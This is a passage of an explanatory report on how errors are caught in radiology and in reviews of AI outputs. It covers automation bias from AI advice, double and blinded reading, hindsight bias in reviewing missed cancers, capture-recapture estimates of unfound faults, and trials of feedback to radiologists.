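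Surprisingly, using the software raised the readers' specificity from 21% to 39% on 14 cases without cancer that it had wrongly flagged. One possible explanation is that the software gave each marked area a score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the software. Only two did so with the software, which had flagged three areas but scored none of them above 35.

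The study was small, and nearly half of the software's results were wrong by design, so it cannot show how often such errors would occur in ordinary screening. It does suggest that long experience offers limited protection. By contrast, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms on brain scans swayed inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones. That result comes from only 30 readings at each level of experience.

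Software can also improve readers' overall accuracy while leading them to repeat its errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers became much more accurate with AI, but they still followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality. Agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72%. This was probably partly because more of them were right, but readers who see the same advice can also agree because they made the same mistake.

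A reader may assess a case correctly and still act on bad advice, so an audit that checked only assessments could miss the effect of that advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received risk estimates from a language model, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainees classified the case correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate.

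### Readers who distrust the software

Readers do not always defer to software. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each case showed the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI system, chosen at random. For half the cases, the second readers were told which it was.

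When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from software. Telling the radiologists that the reading came from software raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they also dismissed software marks 13 times when the marks correctly showed a cancer, and they never dismissed a correct mark by a radiologist.

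The second readers had received a summary of the software's accuracy and typical failures before they began, which may explain their caution. Dratsch's radiologists had instead seen it get ten cases right. This and the Scottish results suggest that a visible verdict influences readers more when they trust its source. That trust may be reasonable on average, but it doesn't help them recognise the cases in which the source is wrong.

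Being cautious did not make the second readers independent either. Across all readings in the study, the first reader was wrong about a breast 446 times, and the second reader did not correct 233 of those errors. The study had no group of second readers who had not seen the first verdict, so it cannot show how many of those errors they would have made anyway.

### Showing arguments instead of an answer

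Hiding the first verdict is not always practical when the software's purpose is to advise, but designers can change how the advice appears. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. Participants had to pick out two illegal posts from a feed of twelve and choose the provision of German law that each one broke. European law requires platforms to let users report such content and explain why they think it is illegal.

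One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short reason for it. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. The rest worked without AI. Each person who had AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other, with these results:

| Share choosing the correct provision | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
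|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI advice wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

With wrong advice, the difference was 28 percentage points, even though the version with arguments gave the same wrong provision the strongest support. The participants still had to compare the options before choosing, and many noticed that another provision fitted better.

The small advantage of the single suggestion when the advice was correct could be due to chance. If both measured differences are accurate, showing arguments leads to more correct choices overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. Plausible mistakes, such as suggesting incitement when the post was hate speech, misled people the most and left the most room for improvement. People more often rejected a suggestion that had nothing to do with the post, even when they saw it alone.

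When the advice was correct, participants also took longer to decide with the arguments, at a median of 236 seconds compared with 204 for the single suggestion. The arguments helped them choose the right provision, but their written reasons were no better than those of people with a single suggestion or no AI at all. The participants were members of the public who dealt with only two illegal posts each. A professional reviewer who sees hundreds of cases a day might stop reading the arguments and look only for the option with the strongest support.

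### Errors that both readers make

Blinding prevents one reader from copying another, but it doesn't prevent errors that both readers would make on their own because they learned the same habits or find the same cases hard.

Two readers can miss many of the same cancers even if neither knows what the other decided, because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose each reader misses 20 of every 100 cancers. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about 4 in common. But suppose 80 of the cancers are fairly obvious and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other 20 are subtle and each reader misses 80% of those. Each reader still misses 20 in total, 4 obvious and 16 subtle, but they now have about 13 misses in common, more than three times as many.

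Software that has learned to read mammograms differently from human readers can reveal some of these shared misses. In the British records used in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system flagged 25% of the women whom double reading had cleared but who later had interval cancers. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the software, the new pair detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the human readers had found.

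These numbers probably exaggerate the benefit. The software flagged more women than the first readers did, which by itself would catch more cancers. It also marked the exact location of the later tumour in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged, so some of the others may have been flagged by chance. And in many interval cancers no tumour was visible at screening, so these were not shared mistakes.

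A test in live screening gives a better idea of what a different kind of reader can add. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software flagged 1,345 examinations for an additional check by senior readers, who recalled 55 of the women. Of those, 11 had cancer. These 11 women benefited from a reader with different weaknesses, but finding each cancer took more than 120 extra checks.

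Output reviewers can share errors in the same way. Two reviewers who have learned the same mistaken rule will agree even when they work independently, and so will two who lack the knowledge to spot a false claim in a fluent answer. An organisation that examines only disagreements will not find these errors. It needs evidence from outside the pair, such as an expert's check of outputs that both reviewers passed, or a later failure of code that both approved.

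## When a second look finds a discrepancy, was the first reader wrong?

A discrepancy on a yes-or-no question proves that one of the two readers is wrong, but not which one. Suppose two equally good readers judge the same 10,000 cases. Each errs on 3% of them, and their errors are unrelated. On average, we would expect these results:

| | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First reader right | 9,409 | 291 |
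| First reader wrong | 291 | 9 |

The two readers disagree on 582 cases, or 5.8%, and in half of these the second reader erred. A department that blamed the first reader for every discrepancy would report an error rate of 5.8%, almost double the true 3%. Nobody would notice the nine cases that both readers got wrong, and there would be many more of these if the two readers found the same cases hard.

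A discrepancy is stronger evidence against the first reader if the second is more skilled. If the second reader erred on only 1% of cases, the first would be wrong in about 75% of their disagreements. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, specialists in bone and joint imaging re-read 2,326 examinations already reported elsewhere. In 610 of them (26%), the two reports differed in ways likely to change the patient's care. Pathology results later settled 407 of these cases, and the specialists were right in 82% of those. Most of the original reports in this group were therefore probably wrong, but a hospital that always believed the specialist would have been mistaken in almost one case in five.

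### How little routine scoring finds

Routine peer review finds very few discrepancies. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot in 2009 and 2010 at a group practice of about 80 radiologists in Edmonton, Canada. When one of ten reviewers was reporting a new scan, software sometimes prompted the reviewer to score a colleague's report of the patient's earlier scan, with cases chosen at random.

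The reviewers scored 1,705 reports and agreed with 99.1% of them. They found 12 discrepancies, ten of which were classed as clinically significant. Here, that meant a radiologist should usually or almost always get the finding right. The label did not measure danger to the patient, so the ten included both reduced blood flow to the heart and a stable, calcified spot on a shoulder blade.

A committee examined all ten cases and decided that the original report was wrong each time. So when these reviewers objected strongly, they were probably right (a high positive predictive value). But the pilot could not measure the reviewers' sensitivity, because nobody checked the reports they had agreed with.

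Other studies using RADPEER scores found discrepancies in 2.9% to 4.4% of cases and clinically significant ones in 0.2% to 3.0%. Some of this variation comes from the reviewers. At one institution, the share of reports given the mildest discrepancy score ranged from 0% to 7.3%, depending on the radiologist.

### When the reviewer cannot see the report

Experts disagree far more often when they read a scan afresh. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes an experiment that Abujudeh and colleagues ran at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010. Three experienced radiologists re-read 60 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis without seeing the original reports, half of which they had written themselves. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Differences in skill or training cannot explain why radiologists disagreed with themselves,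 so some scans are apparently hard enough for the same expert to reach different conclusions on different days.

Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, tested blinded re-reading in ordinary hospital work. Over a year in Montreal, they picked 119 head scans at random, hid the first report and put each scan into the next day's work as if it were new. The eight neuroradiologists knew a study was under way but could not tell which scans belonged to it. In 15% of cases, the two reports contradicted each other on a clinically relevant finding, or only one mentioned it. For example, one reader would report that a brain tumour had returned and the other would not. The researchers had expected about 5%.

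One likely reason reviewers in Edmonton found so much less is that they could see the original report. Guérin and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' meta-analysis of CT studies, in which reviewers found major discrepancies in 2.0% of cases when they could see the original report and 12.1% when they could not. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 29.4%, but even its lower end is more than double the first. A reviewer who has read the report may confirm the abnormality it mentions and stop looking.

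Reviewers also seem reluctant to mark colleagues down. The American College of Radiology surveyed more than 300 practices that use RADPEER, and Radiology Business reports that many respondents thought errors went unreported because reviewers feared offending others or getting them punished. In one study that the Edmonton researchers cite, some reviewers gave a score of 1, for agreement, but wrote comments that would have justified a 2.

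Difficult cases may also go unreviewed. The Edmonton reviewers left 24% of their assigned cases unscored, and one completed only 75 of 288. Some of the unscored cases had missing images or other technical problems, but radiologists who are short of time probably skip the most complex cases first. The pilot also left out CT and MRI scans, which produce more disagreement than simpler images.

Errors that reviewers overlooked or kept quiet about explain only part of the gap. Many ordinary images are normal, which leaves little to miss. The Edmonton reviewers, for example, found no discrepancies in 385 mammograms. Blinded re-reading also counts the second reader's mistakes along with the first reader's. If two readers are equally likely to err and their errors are unrelated, a 26% disagreement rate on a yes-or-no question means each is wrong about 15% of the time. Most of the Montreal discrepancies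 made little difference to the patient's treatment. Routine review scores probably understate how often first readers err, while disagreement rates from blinded re-reading overstate it.

### Reviewers disagree about what counts as an error

After someone notices a discrepancy, a reviewer still has to decide how serious it is. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialist radiologists used RADPEER to score the same 25 cases from a hospital's quality database. They saw the images and a description of the discrepancy, but not the original report or the name of the radiologist who wrote it.

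Their scores had a kappa of 0.11, little better than chance. Many departments examine a case further only if it scores 3 or 4, so the researchers also checked whether the radiologists agreed on which cases scored that high. The kappa was only 0.20. In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists did not all agree that there was a discrepancy.

Because 21 people scored each case and a single dissenter prevents unanimity, that last figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Somebody had also already disputed these cases, and reviewers would agree more often on ordinary ones. But scores matter mainly in disputed cases, and in these the score depended heavily on who gave it.

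Scoring can be reliable when the task is narrower. In the musculoskeletal study, two trainee specialists used a five-point scale to rate how much the old and new written reports differed, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.93). That task is much easier than looking at a scan and deciding whether a competent colleague should have noticed something, so their agreement does not show that they could have said which report was right.

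### Estimating an error rate without the right answers

If reviewers make mistakes too, their disagreements with each other might show how many. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical method based on this idea, developed at the company Covera Health. It applies to findings that radiologists can grade, such as whether a knee ligament is normal, partly torn or completely torn.

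First, three reviewers grade the same 300 examinations. The method uses how often they agree on each grade to estimate how likely each grade is to be correct, for every combination of an original verdict and a reviewer's verdict. Suppose the original reader reported a normal ligament and the reviewer sees a partial tear. In the researchers' example, the reviewer has a 60% probability of being right and the original reader has a 34% probability. In the remaining 6% of cases, the ligament is completely torn and both are wrong.

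A single reviewer then checks a sample of each radiologist's cases. The discrepancy over the ligament would count as 0.66 of an error for the original reader, since that is the probability that the first verdict was wrong. The method adds up these fractions to estimate the radiologist's error rate.

Äijö and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, in which 100 radiologists each misgraded 17% of cases and the reviewers misgraded between 13% and 22%. The table compares the estimates with those from other kinds of review:

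| Method | Median estimate (true rate 17%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, every discrepancy counted as an error | 26% | 18–36% |
| Majority of three reviewers, same total number of reviews | 20% | 6–37% |
| Majority of three reviewers, three times as many reviews | 20% | 12–29% |
| New method | 16% | 11–22% |
| Imaginary reviewer who is never wrong | 17% | 10–25% |

The first row overcounts errors, as in the example of the two equally good readers, because it counts the reviewers' mistakes as the radiologists' errors. A majority of three reviewers reduces the problem, but the majority is sometimes wrong too.

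The simulation favored the new method because the chance of an error depended only on the reader and the true grade, so no partial tear was harder to see than any other. In reality, reviewers often make the same mistake on the same hard case, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence that they were right.

All 100 radiologists also had the same error rate. The new method's estimates varied less than those of a reviewer who is never wrong, which is possible because the method interprets each discrepancy using averages for the whole group, pulling every estimate towards the average. That helps when everyone is average, but it would probably make an unusually poor radiologist look better than she is. Finding such radiologists is one of the uses the researchers suggest.

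A department would also need to repeat the first step for each type of finding, and again whenever its reviewers changed much. It would then have a better estimate of an error rate, but it still would not know who was right about a particular ligament.

### Hindsight and the missed cancer

A later diagnosis may not settle whether the first reader was wrong. If a woman develops breast cancer a year after a normal screening result, reviewers can look at the old mammogram and check whether the tumour was already visible. But they know that she developed cancer, which the first reader did not know. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe, wrongly, that they would have predicted it.

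Researchers can measure the effect by having reviewers look at old mammograms under two conditions. In a blinded review, the mammograms are mixed with those of women without cancer. In an informed review, the reviewers know that every woman later had cancer. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) describes a Swedish comparison of this kind by Moberg and colleagues, which used interval cancers. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) reports a larger one from Norway, also on interval cancers. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, which looked at cancers that were too small to feel but showed up on a later mammogram.

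| | Cancer missed or visible, blinded review | Cancer missed or visible, informed review |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 59 interval cancers | 12–15% | 25–27% |
| Norway, 231 interval cancers | 20–23% | 34–36% |
| Harvey and colleagues | 41% | 75% |

In Stockholm and in Harvey's study, reviewers found nearly twice as many missed or visible cancers when they knew the outcome. The Stockholm reviewers apparently knew that each woman had developed cancer but not where, since they sometimes marked the wrong area or even the wrong breast. Just knowing that there was a cancer to find seems to have made them more suspicious.

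In the English review of interval cancers, reviewers examine the old mammogram before they see the images from the time of diagnosis, so they cannot look straight at the site of the tumour. But they presumably still know that the woman had cancer. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a stricter pilot that mixed such mammograms into routine screening work. Readers who did not know about them flagged some of the cancers less often than informed reviewers did.

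The threshold for calling a cancer "missed" can matter even more than hindsight. The Norwegian researchers also tried counting a cancer as missed only if at least four of their six radiologists rated it suspicious enough. When a rating of "probably benign" was enough, 16.8% of the interval cancers qualified. When the rating had to be "probably malignant", only three of the 231 (1.3%) did.

A later Norwegian study shows how a lenient threshold can mislead. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024) asked five radiologists to review the earlier images of 91 women whose cancer was found at their next screening. The blinded review counted a cancer as missed if at least two radiologists rated the earlier examination "probably benign" or worse, and 43% met that threshold. When the same radiologists discussed the cases with all the information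 available, they classed only 19% as missed, because they required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer.

Blinding made radiologists more lenient towards the first readers in the other studies, but not in this one. However, the blinded rule also flagged 48% of the 90 women whose next screening was normal. Because it flagged healthy women at least as often as women with cancer, it cannot show that anyone missed a tumour. If the study had left out the healthy women, the 43% would have looked like a serious failure by the first readers.

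Hindsight does not explain everything, though. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening*, checked how the original readers had scored mammograms that informed reviewers later classified. At least one of the two original readers had marked something as possibly suspicious in 21% of the interval cancers that the reviewers classified as missed, compared with 8% of the cancers they did not consider visible. The original readers did not know the outcome, so the "missed" mammograms must have looked more suspicious on average.

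Still, in the other 79% of the "missed" interval cancers, two readers had independently seen nothing worth marking. Either both made the same mistake, or the reviewers noticed the tumour only because they knew it was there. The scores don't show which happened.

A radiologist can also be wrong without having read the image badly. Brady points out that the word "error" implies that the correct answer is beyond dispute and that the radiologist should have reached it. He quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which accepted that a radiologist can take reasonable care and still miss an abnormality that the average radiologist would have found. To judge the first reader fairly, a department should find out how often comparable readers flag the same image under normal working conditions. An informed review is more useful for showing which early signs of the tumour were visible.

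### Random samples and volunteered cases

How a department selects cases for review also affects what it can learn from them. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes a comparison by Jason Itri and colleagues in one abdominal imaging department. In a year of RADPEER-style random review, radiologists scored nearly 1,700 cases and found 44 minor discrepancies and nothing more serious. In a year when radiologists submitted cases they thought contained errors, they collected 190, of which 94 were significant and 36 were major.

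The submitted cases gave the department more to discuss, but it cannot calculate an error rate from them. The 130 serious errors would be 1.3% of 10,000 scans but 0.13% of 100,000. Even if the department knew how many scans it had read, it would not know how many errors went unnoticed or unreported. If submissions doubled the next year, the radiologists might be making more mistakes, or they might have become more willing to report them.

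The mix of submitted cases can mislead in the same way. In *Peer learning in emergency radiology* (2022), 46% of the cases chosen for a department's learning conferences were errors of perception, in which the radiologist did not notice an abnormality. The organisers looked for instructive cases, so the percentage among all the department's mistakes could be different.

Random selection solves this problem only if the reviewers recognise the errors in the sample. If Itri's reviewers had recognised every serious error, finding none in 1,700 cases would mean that the true rate was very probably below 0.2%. If they overlooked most of them, the same result would be weak evidence that the department's reports were safe. A larger sample would not help, because it would measure more precisely how often reviewers object rather than how often first readers err.

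The Montreal study combined random selection with blinding, which is the better design for estimating a rate. But a third doctor had to compare every pair of reports, and the team completed only 119 cases in a year.

Random samples are often too small to judge one person's accuracy. A radiologist who errs on 3% of cases would average three errors per random sample of 100. By chance, she would have none in about one sample in 20 and six or more in about one in 12. The Edmonton pilot produced only about 30 reviews for each of the 57 radiologists who did most of the clinic work. That was enough to estimate how often reviewers objected across the practice, but not to rank the radiologists.

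### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two reviewers who work independently can sometimes estimate how many faulty answers they have both missed. Suppose they check the same large batch of chatbot answers. One finds 40 faulty answers and the other finds 38, with 30 in common, so together they have found 48.

The second reviewer found 30 of the first reviewer's 40, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the faults in the batch, her 38 imply a total of about 51. The general formula multiplies the two reviewers' counts and divides by the number in common:

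40 × 38 ÷ 30 ≈ 51

That leaves about three faults that neither reviewer found. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many in the next catch are already marked.

The estimate assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a fault the first reviewer found as one the first reviewer missed. This fails if some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose the batch really contains 100 faulty answers, 36 with obvious faults and 64 with subtle ones. Each reviewer has a 90% chance of spotting each obvious fault and a 10% chance of spotting each subtle one. On average, each would find about 39 faults, with about 30 in common. The formula would again give a total of about 51, roughly half the true number.

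The estimate would also be too low if neither reviewer knew how to recognise a certain kind of fault, since those faults would not appear in any of the three counts. Letting one reviewer see the other's marks would lower the estimate further, because each copied mark adds to the overlap and makes the search look more complete.

False alarms distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose that four of the ten answers flagged only by the first reviewer are sound, and so are four of the eight flagged only by the second. The reviewers then correctly flagged 36 and 34 answers, with 30 in common, and the estimated total falls from 51 to about 41. So before using the formula, someone has to check the disputed answers against the best available reference standard and decide which reviewer was right.

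## Do radiologists become more accurate after feedback on their errors?

When a department finds that a first reader made an error, it can tell her. To learn whether this feedback makes her more accurate, researchers have to compare her later verdicts with those of radiologists who received none. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of feedback from that of growing experience, new equipment or easier cases.

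Few studies meet this standard. Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014) reported in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation* that theirs was only the second published randomised trial of a way to improve how radiologists read mammograms. The first trial gave radiologists statistics on their own performance and did not lower their recall rates. Geller's trial gave radiologists practice cases with explained answers, which improved some of their scores on a later test.

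### An hour of statistics

Radiologists in the United States recall more women after breast screening than radiologists in other countries. Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall*, tested an online course, about an hour long, meant to lower the recall rate. The first part was audit feedback, which showed each radiologist her own sensitivity, specificity, recall rate, positive predictive value and cancer detection rate beside national benchmarks and her peers' figures. The second part showed how rare breast cancer was among her own patients, and the third covered how fear of a lawsuit can lead to needless recalls. She could then write down what she planned to change.

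The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to take the course immediately or, as a control group, later. They compared recall rates in ordinary practice during the nine months before the study and the nine months after the first group finished, when the control group had not yet started.

The course may have helped a little, but recall rates can evidently fall by as much without the full course. Rates fell from 11.2% to 10.4% among radiologists who took it early and rose from 8.7% to 9.2% in the control group. But they also fell, from 11.0% to 9.4%, among radiologists who had been due to take the course early and never completed it.

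The result reversed once the researchers adjusted for each radiologist's usual recall rate and for differences between the women. The odds of recalling a woman then rose 12% more in the course group than in the control group (odds ratio 1.12). For a radiologist who recalls 10% of women, that would be an increase to about 11%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.27, so the increase could just about be due to chance, and the researchers called the result a null effect. The interval almost excludes a reduction, but it is probably too narrow, because the model apparently did not account for differences between radiologists in how much their recall rates drifted over time.

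Drop-out is a bigger problem. Of 196 eligible radiologists, 74 agreed to take part, 41 completed the course and 32 had the data needed for the analysis. Only nine of those 32 were controls. Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if most people stay in them, and these nine had waited for months and still took the course. They also started with a lower recall rate than the other group. Including controls who never took the course barely changed the odds ratio, which was 1.11, but that analysis still left out the people who had dropped out of the other group.

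Even a clear fall in recalls would not have shown that radiologists had become more accurate, because a radiologist who recalls fewer women may also miss more cancers. The trial did test whether statistics change what radiologists do, and even those who set themselves realistic goals for reducing recalls did not reduce them. Carney and colleagues suspected that a single hour was too little and that radiologists would need continuing assessment until a new habit formed.

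### Practice cases with explained answers

In Geller's trial, 119 radiologists first took a test of 109 mammograms. The researchers then randomly assigned them to self-paced lessons on a computer disc, a one-day seminar with experts, or a control group that received no lessons until the trial was over. In all, 102 radiologists finished a second test of 110 mammograms, in nearly all cases three to nine months after the training.

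The lessons used 40 new cases, 18 of them cancers, with the kinds of findings that participants had often missed or misjudged on the first test. For each case, a radiologist using the disc decided whether to recall the woman and marked the most important spot. The program immediately showed whether the radiologist was right, then displayed the images again with any important finding marked and a short explanation of why an expert would or would not recall the woman. The seminar covered the same cases over eight hours. Everyone answered each case, the group's anonymous answers appeared on a screen, and an expert discussed them and took questions.

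The researchers scored the tests against two reference standards. One was whether doctors had diagnosed cancer within a year. The other was whether a panel of three experts would have recalled the woman, which also covers harmless findings that look suspicious enough to need further tests. For sensitivity, a radiologist got credit only if she marked the right place. These are the average scores before and after:

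| | Disc | Seminar | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, expert recall | 52.3% → 63.1% | 51.3% → 61.2% | 54.4% → 61.4% |
| Sensitivity, actual cancer | 66.1% → 69.8% | 62.0% → 66.1% | 65.5% → 65.8% |
| Specificity, women without cancer | 65.8% → 67.8% | 69.3% → 69.2% | 64.1% → 67.5% |
| Positive predictive value, expert recall | 46.2% → 51.5% | 48.5% → 50.7% | 44.4% → 49.4% |

After adjustment for the first test, the disc group improved more than the control group at flagging cases that the experts would have recalled (odds ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.81). The odds ratio for actual cancers was similar, at 1.28, but its confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.92, so there may have been no benefit. The second test contained only 15 cancers, so finding one more or one fewer changed a radiologist's sensitivity by almost seven percentage points.

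The trial's largest reported benefit was in positive predictive value, the share of cases flagged by a radiologist that the experts would also have recalled. The odds of a flagged case being one of these rose 1.94 times as much in the disc group as in the control group. However, the unadjusted averages rose by nearly the same amount, 5.3 percentage points with the disc and 4.9 without it, and the share of radiologists who improved was slightly lower in the disc group (64% against 70%). The benefit appears only after statistical adjustment, mainly for the four versions of the first test, which differed in difficulty and in the number of cancers. Adjusting for these differences makes sense, but the result depends so heavily on the adjustment that it deserves less confidence than the figure of 1.94 suggests.

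The seminar seems to have done worse than the disc. In the table, its participants' specificity barely changed, while the controls became better at recognizing healthy women as healthy. The seminar group's specificity therefore fell relative to the controls', with an odds ratio of 0.79 for women without cancer. The seminar group may also have been unusual, because radiologists with a good reason for not attending on the day were randomly reassigned to one of the other two groups. This probably left the seminar with fewer of the busiest radiologists.

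The controls may have improved for several reasons. They grew used to the software and to reading digitised films, and some of them had taken a harder version of the first test. The researchers also sent every participant, including the controls, an audit report comparing her first test with the experts' answers and her peers' results. The trial therefore compared explained cases plus the report with the report alone. If the report helped, the table understates how much the disc would help someone who otherwise got no feedback.

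Chance could account for some of the findings. The researchers compared two forms of training with the control group on four measures and two reference standards, making 16 comparisons. Five reached the usual threshold for statistical significance or were exactly at it, when we would expect about one by chance. None of the five would remain significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, although that correction is harsh for measures that overlap as much as these do. The researchers had planned for 160 participants but had only 102.

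The panel that set the expert standard also wrote the explanations, so radiologists who used the disc may partly have learned what those three experts tend to recall. That would still be useful if following the experts' habits helps radiologists find more cancers, but the trial could not confirm that it does.

Test scores also don't translate directly into performance at work. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* appears to describe the same 110 mammograms that Geller's trial used. It reports that the radiologists who first read these films in practice recalled 13 of the 15 women with cancer, or 87%. Participants in Geller's trial found about two-thirds of the cancers, but they had to mark the right place and worked from poorer copies of the films, and no patient depended on their answers. Geller and colleagues planned to check later whether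 the participants' recall rates in practice had changed.

### Feedback in the rest of medicine

Researchers have tested audit feedback far more often on other kinds of medical work. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Audit and feedback* in 2026. It covers 292 randomised trials found in searches up to June 2020. In 177 of them, the reviewers could compare how often health professionals followed recommended practice with and without feedback.

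The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and about a quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials, the average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). They rated this evidence as moderately certain. Some of the benefit may come from teaching, which more than half of the groups in the trials also received in some form.

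Feedback worked better when it covered the recipient's own work rather than a team's, compared her with top performers or a benchmark, came through a respected colleague she knew, involved discussion as well as written figures, and included a specific plan. People who started from a low level improved more. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between trials, so they may have other causes. For example, researchers may have repeated feedback when they expected a habit to be hard to change.

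Almost half of the trials dealt with prescribing and about a third with ordering tests. Success in these trials meant following recommendations more often, which is different from spotting a tumour one would previously have missed. The review is therefore better evidence about radiologists' recall rates than about their ability to find cancer. Carney's result is slightly surprising, because recalling a woman is a form of ordering tests, and the course used individual data, benchmarks and goals. However, the course did not have a trusted colleague go through the figures with the radiologist.

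### Conferences on missed cases

Hospitals more often discuss errors in meetings. In *Using focused missed-case conferences to reduce discrepancies in musculoskeletal studies* (2011), Jason Itri and colleagues at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania studied how such meetings affected residents, who are trainee radiologists. They reviewed a year of major discrepancies in bone and joint X-rays that trainees had read while on call, and listed 31 common and important injuries that had been missed or misread. They presented these cases to the residents between July and October 2009. Fellows, who have finished their general training and are specialising further, also read X-rays on call but did not attend.

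| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: major discrepancies on the 31 injuries | 55 | 18 |
| Fellows: major discrepancies on the 31 injuries | 25 | 21 |
| Residents: major discrepancy rate, all bone and joint X-rays | 1.19% | 0.87% |
| Fellows: major discrepancy rate, all bone and joint X-rays | 1.55% | 1.46% |

The residents' discrepancies on the listed injuries fell by 67%. A lighter workload cannot explain the drop, because AuntMinnie's *Missed-case conferences improve patient care* reports 5,326 X-rays in the first year and 5,272 in the second.

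But the overall rate fell by only about a quarter. If AuntMinnie's totals are the ones behind the overall rates, residents had about 63 major discrepancies of all kinds in the first year and 46 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The listed injuries accounted for 55 of the first total and 18 of the second, so all other discrepancies would have risen from about 8 to about 28.

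One reason may be how the researchers chose the injuries. They listed injuries that someone had missed that year, and some of those misses were bad luck. Even without a conference, we would expect radiologists to miss those injuries less often the next year and to miss others instead. This is called regression to the mean, and it can make almost any response to a run of errors look effective.

The fellows' results help to show how much of the improvement this explains. Injuries were put on the list partly because fellows had missed them, so the fellows' misses should have fallen for the same reason, but they fell by only 16%. If the fellows' workload stayed about the same, the gap between the two groups is larger than chance would usually produce. The conferences therefore probably taught residents to recognise the injuries covered, but it is less certain that residents made many fewer errors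 overall.

Attendance at the conferences depended on rank, so the two groups differed from the start. Residents are still learning the basics and may improve quickly with or without the conferences. The group on call probably also changed somewhat from year to year.

A similar study, *Using a web-based application to enhance resident training and improve performance on-call* (2010), followed 22 residents whose preliminary reports senior radiologists later checked. The researchers tracked the corrections with software, then held conferences on three injuries: shoulder separations, fluid in the elbow joint, and fractures of cartilage and the bone beneath it. Missed cases of these injuries fell by 64%. The published summary mentions no comparison group, and regression to the mean probably again explains part of the drop, because the researchers chose the topics from recent misses.

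Itri's department later included ten such conferences in a three-week course that residents take before they work on call, which is a reasonable use of the results. The results are weaker evidence about the British learning meetings described earlier, where qualified radiologists discuss a changing mix of cases and may never revisit the same kind of error.

### Practice sets of mammograms

Several countries let screening readers practise on sets of mammograms with known outcomes. In Britain, every breast screening reader must take part in PERFORMS, which issues a set of 60 cases twice a year. A similar Australian scheme, BREAST, typically uses 60 cases, about 20 of them cancers. *Radiologist Self-training* explains that BREAST gives readers their overall scores and a comparison with other radiologists, then shows them where any cancer was in each case and how close they came to locating it.

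In October 2021, the organisers of PERFORMS added an optional set to help readers recognise features that don't need a recall. In an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, Yan Chen and colleagues compared 317 readers' scores in the regular rounds before and after this set. Afterwards, the readers recalled 34.5% of cases, down from 37.1%. They returned to routine screening 88.0% of the women who needed no recall, up from 83.3%.

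These changes are in the intended direction, but the regular rounds may not have been equally difficult. The abstract doesn't report whether the readers missed more cancers. It also gives no results for readers who took both rounds but skipped the optional set, who would have been a useful comparison group.

*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, by an Australian team (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), found an improvement but also a less welcome change. In the study, 25 radiologists in Vietnam read a set of mammograms that mostly showed one type of cancer, which appears as a mass with spikes radiating from it. Earlier work had shown that Vietnamese radiologists often missed these masses. The 25 radiologists then saw which cases they had got wrong and read a second set with a wider mix of cancers.

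The radiologists' detection rate for spiked masses was about a fifth higher on the second set. Those with less than two years of experience improved most, from 38% of the masses to 53%. More experienced radiologists went from 65% to 69%, which could be due to chance. But specificity across the whole group fell by 18.5% of its earlier level.

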